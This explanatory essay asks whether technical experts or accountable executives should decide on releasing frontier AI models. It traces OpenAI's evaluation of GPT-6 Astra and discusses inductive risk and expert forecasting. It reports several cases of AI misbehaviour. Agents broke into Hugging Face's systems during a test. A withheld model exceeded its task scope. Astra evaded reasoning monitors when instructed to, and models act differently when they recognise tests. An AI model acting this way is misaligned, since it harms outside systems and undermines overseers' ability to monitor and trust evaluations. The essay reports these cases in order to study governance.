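# Who Should Decide Whether to Release a Frontier AI Model: Technical Experts or Accountable Executives

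## What a release decision involves and who takes part

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models. For each new model, the company must decide whether to release it, release it with limits, delay it or withhold it. The choice is hard because the abilities that make these models useful can also make them dangerous. A model that finds security flaws for a bank's engineers can find the same flaws for a thief. The 2023 paper *Frontier AI regulation* added that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that it is hard to stop a capability from spreading.

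Companies mostly make this decision under their own rules. In a call for federal standards, OpenAI acknowledged that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". The law has begun to affect the process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, describes how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, the company itself still determines whether a risk is acceptable.

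### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) calls the common division of models into open and closed a "false dichotomy". Four forms of access matter most for the decisions in dispute here.

Developers use a model internally before releasing it to the public. Employees work with the model, and so do the software agents they run, which are programs in which a model takes actions without a person directing each one. The model can already harm outsiders at this stage. During a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident as one reason to strengthen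 the company's safeguards throughout training.

Under limited access, the company gives access to selected outsiders, such as security firms or research partners. Under general access, anyone who signs up can send requests through an app or a programming interface, but the model stays on the company's servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the work of Shevlane, who described such arrangements as structured access, in which the developer controls the interface and so can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group and widening it, because problems then surface while the developer can still easily update the model or shut it off.

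A company cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, once they are published. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it and retrain it. The company can take down its own download page, but it cannot remove the copies other people hold. The benefit is that outsiders can study and adapt the model without asking permission. Solaiman described the tension across the whole range of release options as one between concentrating power and mitigating risks.

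A company can also delay or withhold a model. In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, according to Kobie (2026) in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. A company that withholds a model from the public must still decide whether staff may use it.

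### From evaluation to launch

GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of that withheld model, is a good case to follow because OpenAI published something at nearly every stage. The company worked under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help.

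Capability tests come first. Staff try to find the most a skilled attacker could do with the model. They test a version that rarely refuses, give it the best available tools, and treat the result as a lower bound. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second test, built from 20 recently disclosed flaws because the earlier ones might have been in the model's training data. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it breached both.

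On August 7, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls, and said it would bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra was Critical.

Even the testing behind a release decision involves judgement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the published report on the model, Astra passed the warning level on three of four biology tests for the High threshold. Two of those three tests may have become too easy to distinguish between models, and OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution. The company also surveyed 14 outside experts to help set warning levels for three newer tests of more dangerous biological skills, and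 called the task difficult.

The next step is to test the safeguards. For Astra, these tests had to cover both malicious users and a model acting beyond its instructions. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. The simulation result deserves some caution, since OpenAI added to the system card on September 9, six days after launch, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

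Staff then write two reports on the evidence. One covers capabilities. The other lists the ways severe harm could occur, the evidence for each safeguard, the limits of that evidence and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and thereby accepts the residual risk, which is different from estimating it. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse the decision. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also records why it finds the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

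Outsiders learn less about this stage than about the tests. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that "we believe" the safeguards suffice for release, but it did not mention the SAG's recommendation or name the person who made the decision.

OpenAI gave different groups access to Astra at different times and to different degrees. Inside the company, use was restricted for a period before most staff could run it as a coding agent. On September 3 OpenAI opened it to selected organisations, with paying users and developers to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers received the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate work on closing security holes, according to Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.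 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), one of the launch documents, reported that Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to try.

Monitoring continues for as long as people use the model. Automated classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions and halt those that look unauthorised. OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write the usage rules, watch how people use the models, act against violators and pass what they learn back to the researchers. New products can also reopen the question of release. On September 29, OpenAI updated the system card with a section on always-on agents that run on Astra. Under its policy, a significant change in how it deploys a model can call for new reports.

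### What each participant knows and stands to gain

The table describes the usual positions in a process like OpenAI's. The last column is inferred from each position, and individuals may behave better or worse than their incentives suggest.

| Participant | Part in the process | Knows best | Stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators and safety researchers | Test the model and its safeguards; write the reports | How the model behaved and how far to trust each test | Professional reputation; a job, and perhaps shares, at the company |
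| Outside assessors | Build tests, attack safeguards, give second opinions | Their own field, such as virology or network security | A name for independence; future access and contracts |
| Safety committee | Reviews the evidence and recommends | How the findings compare across areas of risk | Influence with the leaders who receive its advice |
| Chief executive or delegate | Decides | Revenue, customers, rivals and legal exposure | The company's growth; blame for a disaster or for a lost market |
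| Board | Oversees and may reverse | What management and advisers report to it | Reputation and legal exposure as directors |
| Platform safety teams | Monitor use and enforce the rules | How people misuse models in practice | A heavier load if a model launches with weak safeguards |

Nobody in the table knows everything relevant to the decision. An evaluator may not know what a month's delay would cost. A chief executive may read that a model passed a test without learning that the person who ran the test thinks it is poor. Most of the people a bad release would hurt do not work for any of these bodies.

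### Five powers over a release

A participant may hold one or more of five powers. To advise is to give a recommendation that the decision-maker may reject. To certify is to confirm formally that a model meets a stated standard. To veto is to stop a release without the power to order one. To decide is to choose among the forms of release, delay and withholding, and to accept the residual risk. To reverse is to undo someone else's decision.

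An invented case illustrates the differences. A company called Tarn plans to release a new model to all its customers on Thursday. Ruiz, its lead evaluator, has sent the finished product 200 disguised requests for help with a cyberattack, and it complied with 6. Tarn's written standard allows 2. Ruiz thinks two more weeks of work would fix the problem.

If Ruiz can only advise, she writes a memo recommending a delay. The chief executive reads it, judges that monitoring will catch the rare success, and launches on Thursday. He now knows about her finding, and if something goes wrong, he will have to explain why he launched anyway.

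If Tarn cannot launch without her certificate, she has to decide only whether more than 2 requests succeeded. More than 2 did, so she cannot sign, and Tarn does not launch on Thursday. If only 2 had succeeded, she would have had to sign even if she had come to distrust the test itself, because the certificate covers only whether the standard was met.

If she has a veto, she does not have to follow the standard. She can block the launch over the 6 successes, or because she doubts a test the model passed, but she cannot choose what happens instead. If the chief executive returns on Friday with a plan to admit forty vetted customers, she can only block it or let it go ahead.

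If Ruiz makes the decision, she considers the 6 successes alongside the customers who are waiting, the hospital security teams that would use the model for defence, and a rival's launch the following week. She might choose the release to the forty customers, or even the Thursday release, and she has to answer for whichever she chooses.

Finally, suppose the chief executive decides and Ruiz can reverse his decision. He launches the model on Thursday, and on Friday she orders it taken off the servers. Customers lose access, but anyone who got help with an attack on Thursday still has that help. If Tarn had published the weights, her order would do little beyond ending downloads from Tarn's own site.

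In real institutions, the line between advising on a release and vetoing it can be unclear. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, told the Associated Press in an interview that Fortune (2025) republished that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Whether this is advice or a veto depends on what happens if leadership refuses.

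### Two views of who should decide

One view is that technical experts should decide. Whether a model is safe enough depends on what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold, and the people who measure these things understand them best. Executives receive the evidence second-hand and in summary, while under pressure from investors, rivals and a launch date. Some people who hold this view would give experts the whole decision, and others would give them a veto.

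The other view is that executives should make the decision, with a board above them. Deciding to release a model also involves weighing its benefits, the company's finances and its position against competitors, and exposing people to risks they never agreed to. Skill in measuring a model doesn't give anyone special authority over those tradeoffs. Someone must also answer for the outcome to directors, regulators, courts and the public, and it makes little sense to hold someone accountable for a choice that others made. On this view, experts owe the decision-maker a full and candid account of the risk, which the decision-maker must take seriously but isn't bound by.

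## Estimating a risk and deciding to accept it

Both views assume that estimating a model's danger is a different job from deciding whether to accept it. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, while risk acceptance means deciding that the residual risk is worth bearing. Suppose Ruiz, the evaluator at the invented company Tarn, estimates that a Thursday launch carries a 1 in 50 chance of helping someone shut down a hospital's computers. She could refine that assessment with more tests, but she still wouldn't know whether the risk is worth taking.

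If estimating a risk can be separated from deciding to accept it, a company can leave the estimate to technical experts and the decision to its leadership, which resolves much of the dispute. Otherwise, experts who say they are only assessing the risk are already making part of the decision, and the executives who sign it may be approving choices nobody showed them.

American regulators met this problem with toxic chemicals in the 1970s, when scientists, industry and public-interest groups all criticised the procedures that federal agencies were developing to estimate risks to human health. Congress ordered a study of whether to separate the analysis from the policy decisions. The resulting report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), attributed the controversy partly to how unequally the costs and benefits of regulation fall on different groups.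 D. Warner North, a member of the committee that wrote it, said in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that its first recommendation was to distinguish conceptually between risk assessment and risk management, which is the choice of what to do about a risk. The committee also wanted agencies to publish each assessment before they regulated, and to have outside scientists review it.

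The rules for AI have a similar structure. Under the European Union's code of practice, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a company specifies its criteria for an acceptable risk, determines whether the model's risks are acceptable, and then decides whether to proceed. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the company must also settle in advance which levels of capability are unacceptable, which it might otherwise have decided at its own discretion close to launch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has one part on analysing risk and another on accepting it, but the two are not cleanly separated. The part on acceptance covers whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which sounds like a question of fact, and OpenAI describes the answer as partly a "holistic judgment". An argument from the 1950s helps explain why.

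### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. He found earlier arguments, which pointed to the scientist's choice of problem or to ordinary human bias, too weak because a critic can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science and that good method keeps bias down. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so the scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but could be less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic detonation would not start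 an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had put the question in that form at all.

Philosophers call this problem inductive risk: the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, whose cost bears on how much evidence is enough.

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Taken literally, "could not rule out" applies to almost any capable model, because no set of tests can completely exclude the possibility. In practice it means that the evidence for "below Critical" fell short of some standard, and a person had to choose that standard.

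How much testing it takes to rule out a dangerous capability depends on the risk of error a company will accept. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator picks a safety threshold, runs independent trials and counts the successes. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 1% and the model fails every trial. A company that accepts a one in twenty chance of clearing a model right at the threshold needs 299 straight failures to reject a rate of 1% or more, which corresponds to the 95% confidence level. A company that accepts only a one in a hundred chance needs 459. After 350 straight failures, the first company can rule the capability out and the second can't, even though both have the same results from the same model.

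For rare harms, testing may never provide enough evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a harm rate below which no benchmark of feasible size can meet a specified standard of evidence for safety. Above that rate, a clean result on a benchmark of modest size can outweigh a single reproduced failure. So "cannot rule out" may mean that the company hasn't tested enough, or that no feasible test would be enough. Leadership should know which, because delaying release for more testing helps only in the first case.

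OpenAI has leaned towards caution, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This implies that missing a danger would be worse than raising a false alarm, which leads to extra safeguards and delay. That seems reasonable, but it is a value judgement, and others would judge differently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one such disagreement. Righetti argues that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model which passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice build a weapon. Miotti and Wasil want the developer to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as is common in other high-risk sectors. The two sides could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to release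 a model.

### Reporting a probability and leaving the rest to others

An obvious reply is that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, granted that accepting a hypothesis would involve a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should assign probabilities instead. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A degree of confidence high enough for inoculating pet monkeys might be far too low for children, and the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" who will receive it. If she accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all, she fails either the vet or the physician, whereas giving both the same probability lets each decide according to how bad a mistake would be.

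This fits release decisions well. A 10% chance that a model has reached the Critical level might be tolerable if forty vetted security firms will use it under supervision, doubtful if it is for general access, and intolerable if the company plans to publish the weights. Given only a verdict of "Critical" or "not Critical", leadership would tend to treat all three cases the same way. Leadership learns even less from "cannot rule out", which is as true at 2% as at 60%. On Jeffrey's view, Ruiz should give leadership her probability estimate, as a number or a range, with her reasons.

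Companies do some of this. OpenAI reports that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control over a model. But according to AI Frontiers, companies usually compare test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that determining that a hypothesis has probability *p* means accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is *p*, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. This seems logically right, because a person can be 10% confident of something without first accepting that 10% is the correct figure. But it is less helpful to someone who has to write a memo. She must stop testing at some point and write down a number, and whether that number is good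 enough depends partly on what people will do with it.

Jeffrey acknowledged that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that it would be hard to carry out even with one. He also acknowledged that it does not resemble ordinary science, where textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation. He allowed that such difficulties might defeat his own account, but denied that they would save Rudner's.

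Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of the argument concerns the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. A company's reporting form could create the same problem. If Tarn's form offers Ruiz only two boxes, High and Critical, and her estimate lies between them, she has to either round up and risk a needless delay or round down and risk an attack.

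### Choices made before there is an estimate

Even if evaluators do report probabilities, value judgements enter well before that point, according to Douglas (2000) in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Carl Hempel, who coined the term inductive risk, had considered only a scientist's decision to accept a hypothesis. Douglas looked at the earlier stages, in which scientists choose a method, sort the data and interpret them, using cases from research on whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer.

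One of them concerns a set of microscope slides. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats exposed to dioxin. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 count used a new classification system that was supposed to make the job clearer, but they still had to settle their disagreements by majority vote. After that count, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules. Calling every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while calling every one malignant will make it look more dangerous, and industry may pay for needless regulation.

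Scientists can often prevent this by hiding which animals received the chemical. That didn't work here, because the livers of animals given the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning, and those doses also produced most of the borderline cases.

The study was also too small, with 50 female rats at each dose, to detect a 1% rise in cancer. Scientists who saw no significant effect at the lowest dose could conclude either that a small dose is safe or that the experiment could not detect the harm. Countries that assumed a safe dose permitted levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States. A larger study would have reduced both kinds of error, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost roughly $3 million. Tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models can also be too small. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will fail 50 in a row about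 60% of the time.

Evaluators of AI models also face borderline cases. If an agent breaks into a test system after a researcher has given it a hint, they have to decide whether the run counts as a success. They also have to choose how many attempts to allow and which tools to supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently in them than they would in use. An evaluator who sees no dangerous behaviour must therefore decide how far to discount the result. A company's statement that it cannot rule out the Critical level may depend on many such decisions, and an executive who reads a summary will see few of them.

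A large part of Douglas's answer to Jeffrey is that people who use an estimate can't weigh the possible errors if scientists took those risks at a stage the users never see. She also pointed out that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative, which gives scientists a responsibility to consider what happens if they are wrong. On her account, values help determine how much evidence to demand but are not themselves evidence, so wanting a model to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. Values hardly matter when the chance of error is tiny.

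Critics of the argument include Brian MacGillivray, who defends the ideal of value-free risk assessment. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) grant that his objections work against some versions of the inductive-risk argument, but maintain that inquiry still involves tradeoffs that no formal method can resolve. Such tradeoffs are hard to deny in AI testing, because with a fixed number of tests, a stricter standard for calling a model safe will also hold back more models that are safe.

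A company can reasonably have different people estimate a risk and decide whether to accept it. The estimate will still depend on value judgements, but the company can make those judgements explicit. Before testing starts, leadership can tell evaluators how much worse a missed danger would be than a false alarm. Evaluators can report their borderline calls and how the estimate would change if they had decided those differently. Rudner asked for something like this when he wrote that objectivity requires at least being precise about the value judgements in an inquiry.

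### A worked example

An invented example shows how an estimate and a set of values combine. A company is considering whether to release a model. Release would bring a benefit *B* of $2 billion. It might also lead to one severe harm costing *L* = $100 billion, and *p* is the probability of that harm which the release adds. Jeffrey used a standard rule for such choices, the Bayes criterion: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action, and take the action with the higher total. Withholding the model is worth zero. Releasing it is worth *B* − *pL*, which is above zero only if

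*p* < *B*/*L* = 2/100 = 2%.

One expert estimates *p* at 1% and another at 4%.

| | If *p* is 1% | If *p* is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Value of release, counting all the harm | +$1 billion | −$2 billion |
| Value of release to a company that bears a tenth of the harm | +$1.9 billion | +$1.6 billion |

When the company counts all the harm, the decision depends on which of the experts' estimates it uses. A chief executive can't resolve the disagreement through business judgement, because the calculation already includes the commercial figures. Averaging the estimates doesn't resolve it either, because the result depends on the type of average. The arithmetic mean of 1% and 4% is 2.5%, which favours withholding the model. The geometric mean, the square root of 1% times 4%, is exactly 2%, which leaves the company indifferent between releasing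 the model and withholding it.

The 2% cutoff is the value someone places on the benefit divided by what they think the harm would cost, not an experimental result. If they put the harm at $400 billion, the cutoff drops to 0.5% and both risk estimates count against release. At $40 billion, it rises to 5% and both favour release. An evaluator who declares a model too dangerous to release and an executive who calls the risk small have therefore both used a cutoff, whether or not they stated it.

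Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, because most of it falls on strangers whom no court would make it compensate in full. The company then stands to lose $10 billion, so its own cutoff is 2/10, or 20%, and it releases the model on either estimate. If *p* is 4%, the company expects to gain $1.6 billion while outsiders expect to lose $3.6 billion. This can happen even if everyone at the company is careful and honest, and better evaluations wouldn't prevent it unless they raised the estimate above 20%. Giving the decision to executives may therefore give it to people whose cutoff is ten times too high. Giving it to experts helps only if they count the harm to outsiders in full, which they may not do even if they are good at estimating *p*.

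The example assumes that the company's benefit equals the public's, which usually won't be true. Customers may gain more from a model than they pay for it, and some of the company's revenue might otherwise have gone to a rival. The company's cutoff depends on its share of the benefit compared with its share of the harm. If $2 billion is the benefit to everyone, and the company collects a quarter of it while bearing a tenth of the harm, its cutoff is 5%, which is still too high. If it collects only a twentieth of the benefit, its cutoff falls to 1%, and it will withhold some models that the public would be better off having.

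A more serious difficulty is that nobody may know *p*. There is no long record of disasters from frontier models from which to calculate a frequency, and estimates of 1% and 4% may be little better than guesses. The company can decide without an exact figure if every estimate that a reasonable expert could defend lies on the same side of the cutoff, but in the example the estimates fall on both sides. For cases without usable probabilities, Jeffrey discussed Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which in its simplest form picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of release here is a net loss of $98 billion and the worst outcome of withholding is zero, so a company that follows the rule withholds the model. It would do the same if the benefit were $90 billion and the harm almost impossible. Jeffrey thought the rule far too cautious as a general policy but wise in some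 conditions, and he admitted that nobody had an account of what those conditions were. Severe harm from AI seems to be one of them, but this is hard to show.

Calculating *L* also requires an agreed price for harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a harm as severe if one incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Treating those two thresholds as equivalent implies a price of $20 million per death. The much higher threshold in the company's *Preparedness Framework* implies closer to $100 million for each person killed or gravely injured. OpenAI doesn't present either figure as a price, but anyone who includes deaths in *L* has to choose a price, and that choice changes the cutoff. Whatever the price, the people at risk may still object that no gain to others makes up for the loss of their lives.

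## The argument that technical experts should decide

People who want technical experts to control releases seldom set out the whole argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a release is dangerous is mainly a technical question.
2. Technical experts answer that question better than executives do.
3. Much of what the experts know never reaches executives, who see summaries.
4. Executives have stronger reasons than experts to launch.
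5. So experts should decide, or should at least be able to stop a release.

The best-known advocates of this argument want only for experts to be able to veto a release. In *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations*, a response to the first version of that policy, Akash asked OpenAI to grant "veto power" to the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and to the head of the Preparedness team, which tests models for severe risks. If either sees an unacceptably high chance of catastrophe, Akash wrote, "this seems like a good reason to not develop or deploy the model". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, worried that "this structure does not contain veto points". He would have given a veto to the Preparedness team, the SAG, leadership and the board, while leaving reasonable decisions to leadership. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*,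 the revised policy still leaves the final decision to leadership.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws a comparison with rocket launches, where controllers poll every station and "one no is enough" to hold the launch. The paper doesn't reserve that power for technical staff, so its argument supports having a veto more than giving it to experts.

### How much of the question is technical

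Much of the question of whether a model is dangerous is technical. Astra broke into a hardened browser and operating system during testing, and knowing about customers or rivals would not change that result. But, as Rudner argued, deciding how much evidence to demand takes a value judgement. Danger also depends on facts outside the model, such as who would misuse it, how quickly defenders repair their systems, and what attackers can already do with other models.

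Zexun Wang, who works for a Toronto company, makes a version of this objection from the customer's side in *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026). Wang grants that a developer may know its model best, but argues that it doesn't know a customer's contracts, local regulations or chain of approval, and won't bear all the consequences of a mistake that affects that customer. Wang would therefore give the organisation that uses a model the final say over high-impact actions the model takes on its behalf.

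This objection is strongest for decisions made after release. A hospital can decide whether a model may change its patient records, but it can't stop a stranger from using the same model to attack its network. Someone has to consider that danger before release, and Wang accepts that developers need strong authority over the most dangerous capabilities.

Safety staff also make tradeoffs that measurement can't settle. Kobie reported that when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told journalists that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". A model that gives up at every obstacle is safe but leaves work unfinished, while one that keeps pushing may exceed its instructions. The right balance depends partly on what customers need. So the premise is true of some questions, including what a model can do and whether its safeguards work,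 but much less true of whether to launch it.

### What shows expertise when disasters are rare

Long experience of building or testing AI doesn't show that someone is good at predicting whether a release will lead to a catastrophe, because nobody has practiced making such predictions with quick feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. An evaluator can find out almost as quickly whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, and can improve the test if it was a bad one.

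The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a similar problem in politics. In the 1980s, highly credentialed analysts disagreed so deeply about the cold war that he wondered what "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and over 20 years he collected their forecasts on 82,361 questions. Participants rated three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election, by dividing ten points among them (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

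The Journal of Accountancy reported that the experts in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* did no better than monkeys throwing darts. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident". But Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concluded from the book that the experts were bad, other people were worse, and simple algorithms beat the experts. The case for expert control compares experts with executives, and experts who forecast badly might still forecast better than a chief executive.

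Tetlock's main questions looked one, three or five years ahead. *Long range subjective probability* revisits longer-range questions about national borders and nuclear powers that he posed in 1988 and 1997, and the researchers could not score all of them until 2022. A safety researcher who started building a similar long-range record today might have to wait until the 2050s for the results.

### How experts' forecasts about AI have fared

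In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, people who had already made accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants worked through four stages of forecasting and debate between June and October. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

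Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that experts and superforecasters were supposed to converge in their forecasts but didn't. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. None of these figures is about a single release, but advisers who differ this much could easily fall on opposite sides of a company's cutoff for acceptable risk.

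FRI has since scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
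| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it by more. This is weak evidence for the experts. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and experts were further off on some climate technology. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps the experts expected technology in general to advance quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

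Accuracy on the short-term questions had close to zero correlation with views of long-term risk, so the experts' better record on AI benchmarks isn't evidence of whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individuals did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably. A company that wants a probability from its experts should therefore probably ask several of them separately instead of relying on the most senior.

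FRI's newer panel has made similar mistakes. The median expert in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best AI system to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The panel's members also disagreed substantially, so a company that had asked only one could have heard a very different forecast.

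These errors damage the case for experts less than they seem to, because most of them concern models that did not yet exist, whereas someone deciding on a release has a finished model to test. But that person still has to predict how other people will use it, and neither FRI's results nor Tetlock's give much reason to trust anyone's prediction about that.

### Different kinds of competence

Running an evaluation is the skill that AI safety researchers can most easily demonstrate. Other people can repeat the test, and a result such as a model breaking into a computer is clear. Even so, Mowshowitz points out that no small team can draw out everything a model can do the way internet users will after launch. Evaluators therefore have to allow for capabilities they did not find.

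Forecasting misuse requires knowledge of criminals, their targets and the defences between them. A virologist who knows how hard it is to grow a pathogen may not know how many people want to, and a platform safety team may know which tricks attackers use today but not what they would do with a stronger model. The methods for combining such knowledge are also new. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting, "nascent". It adds that guidance on building risk analysis into them is underdeveloped, and that they may not suit a technology that changes this fast.

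An evaluator's training is even less relevant to judging social harm. Suppose Ruiz, Tarn's lead evaluator, believes that the company's model will put many translators out of work. Her tests can show how well the model translates, but not how many translators will lose their jobs, how easily they will find new ones, or whether cheap translation is worth those losses. An economist could help with some of these questions, and the translators would have views on the rest.

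People close to a system can also see a warning sign without recognising it. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that those who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". This is probably often true. But Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in May 2026, engineers at OpenAI saw unauthorised network traffic from the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, and did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Executives, who were further from the evidence, are unlikely to have done better.

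There is also no agreed test of who counts as an expert in AI safety. The 277 experts surveyed for FRI's *AI for Science* (2025) included 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Tom's Hardware reported in *Frontier AI employees alarmed* that a former OpenAI safety employee had called for companies to turn instead to safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation. The choice of experts matters because experts disagree. Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that some insiders think researchers can work out how to control the most advanced models, while others want companies to stop training new ones.

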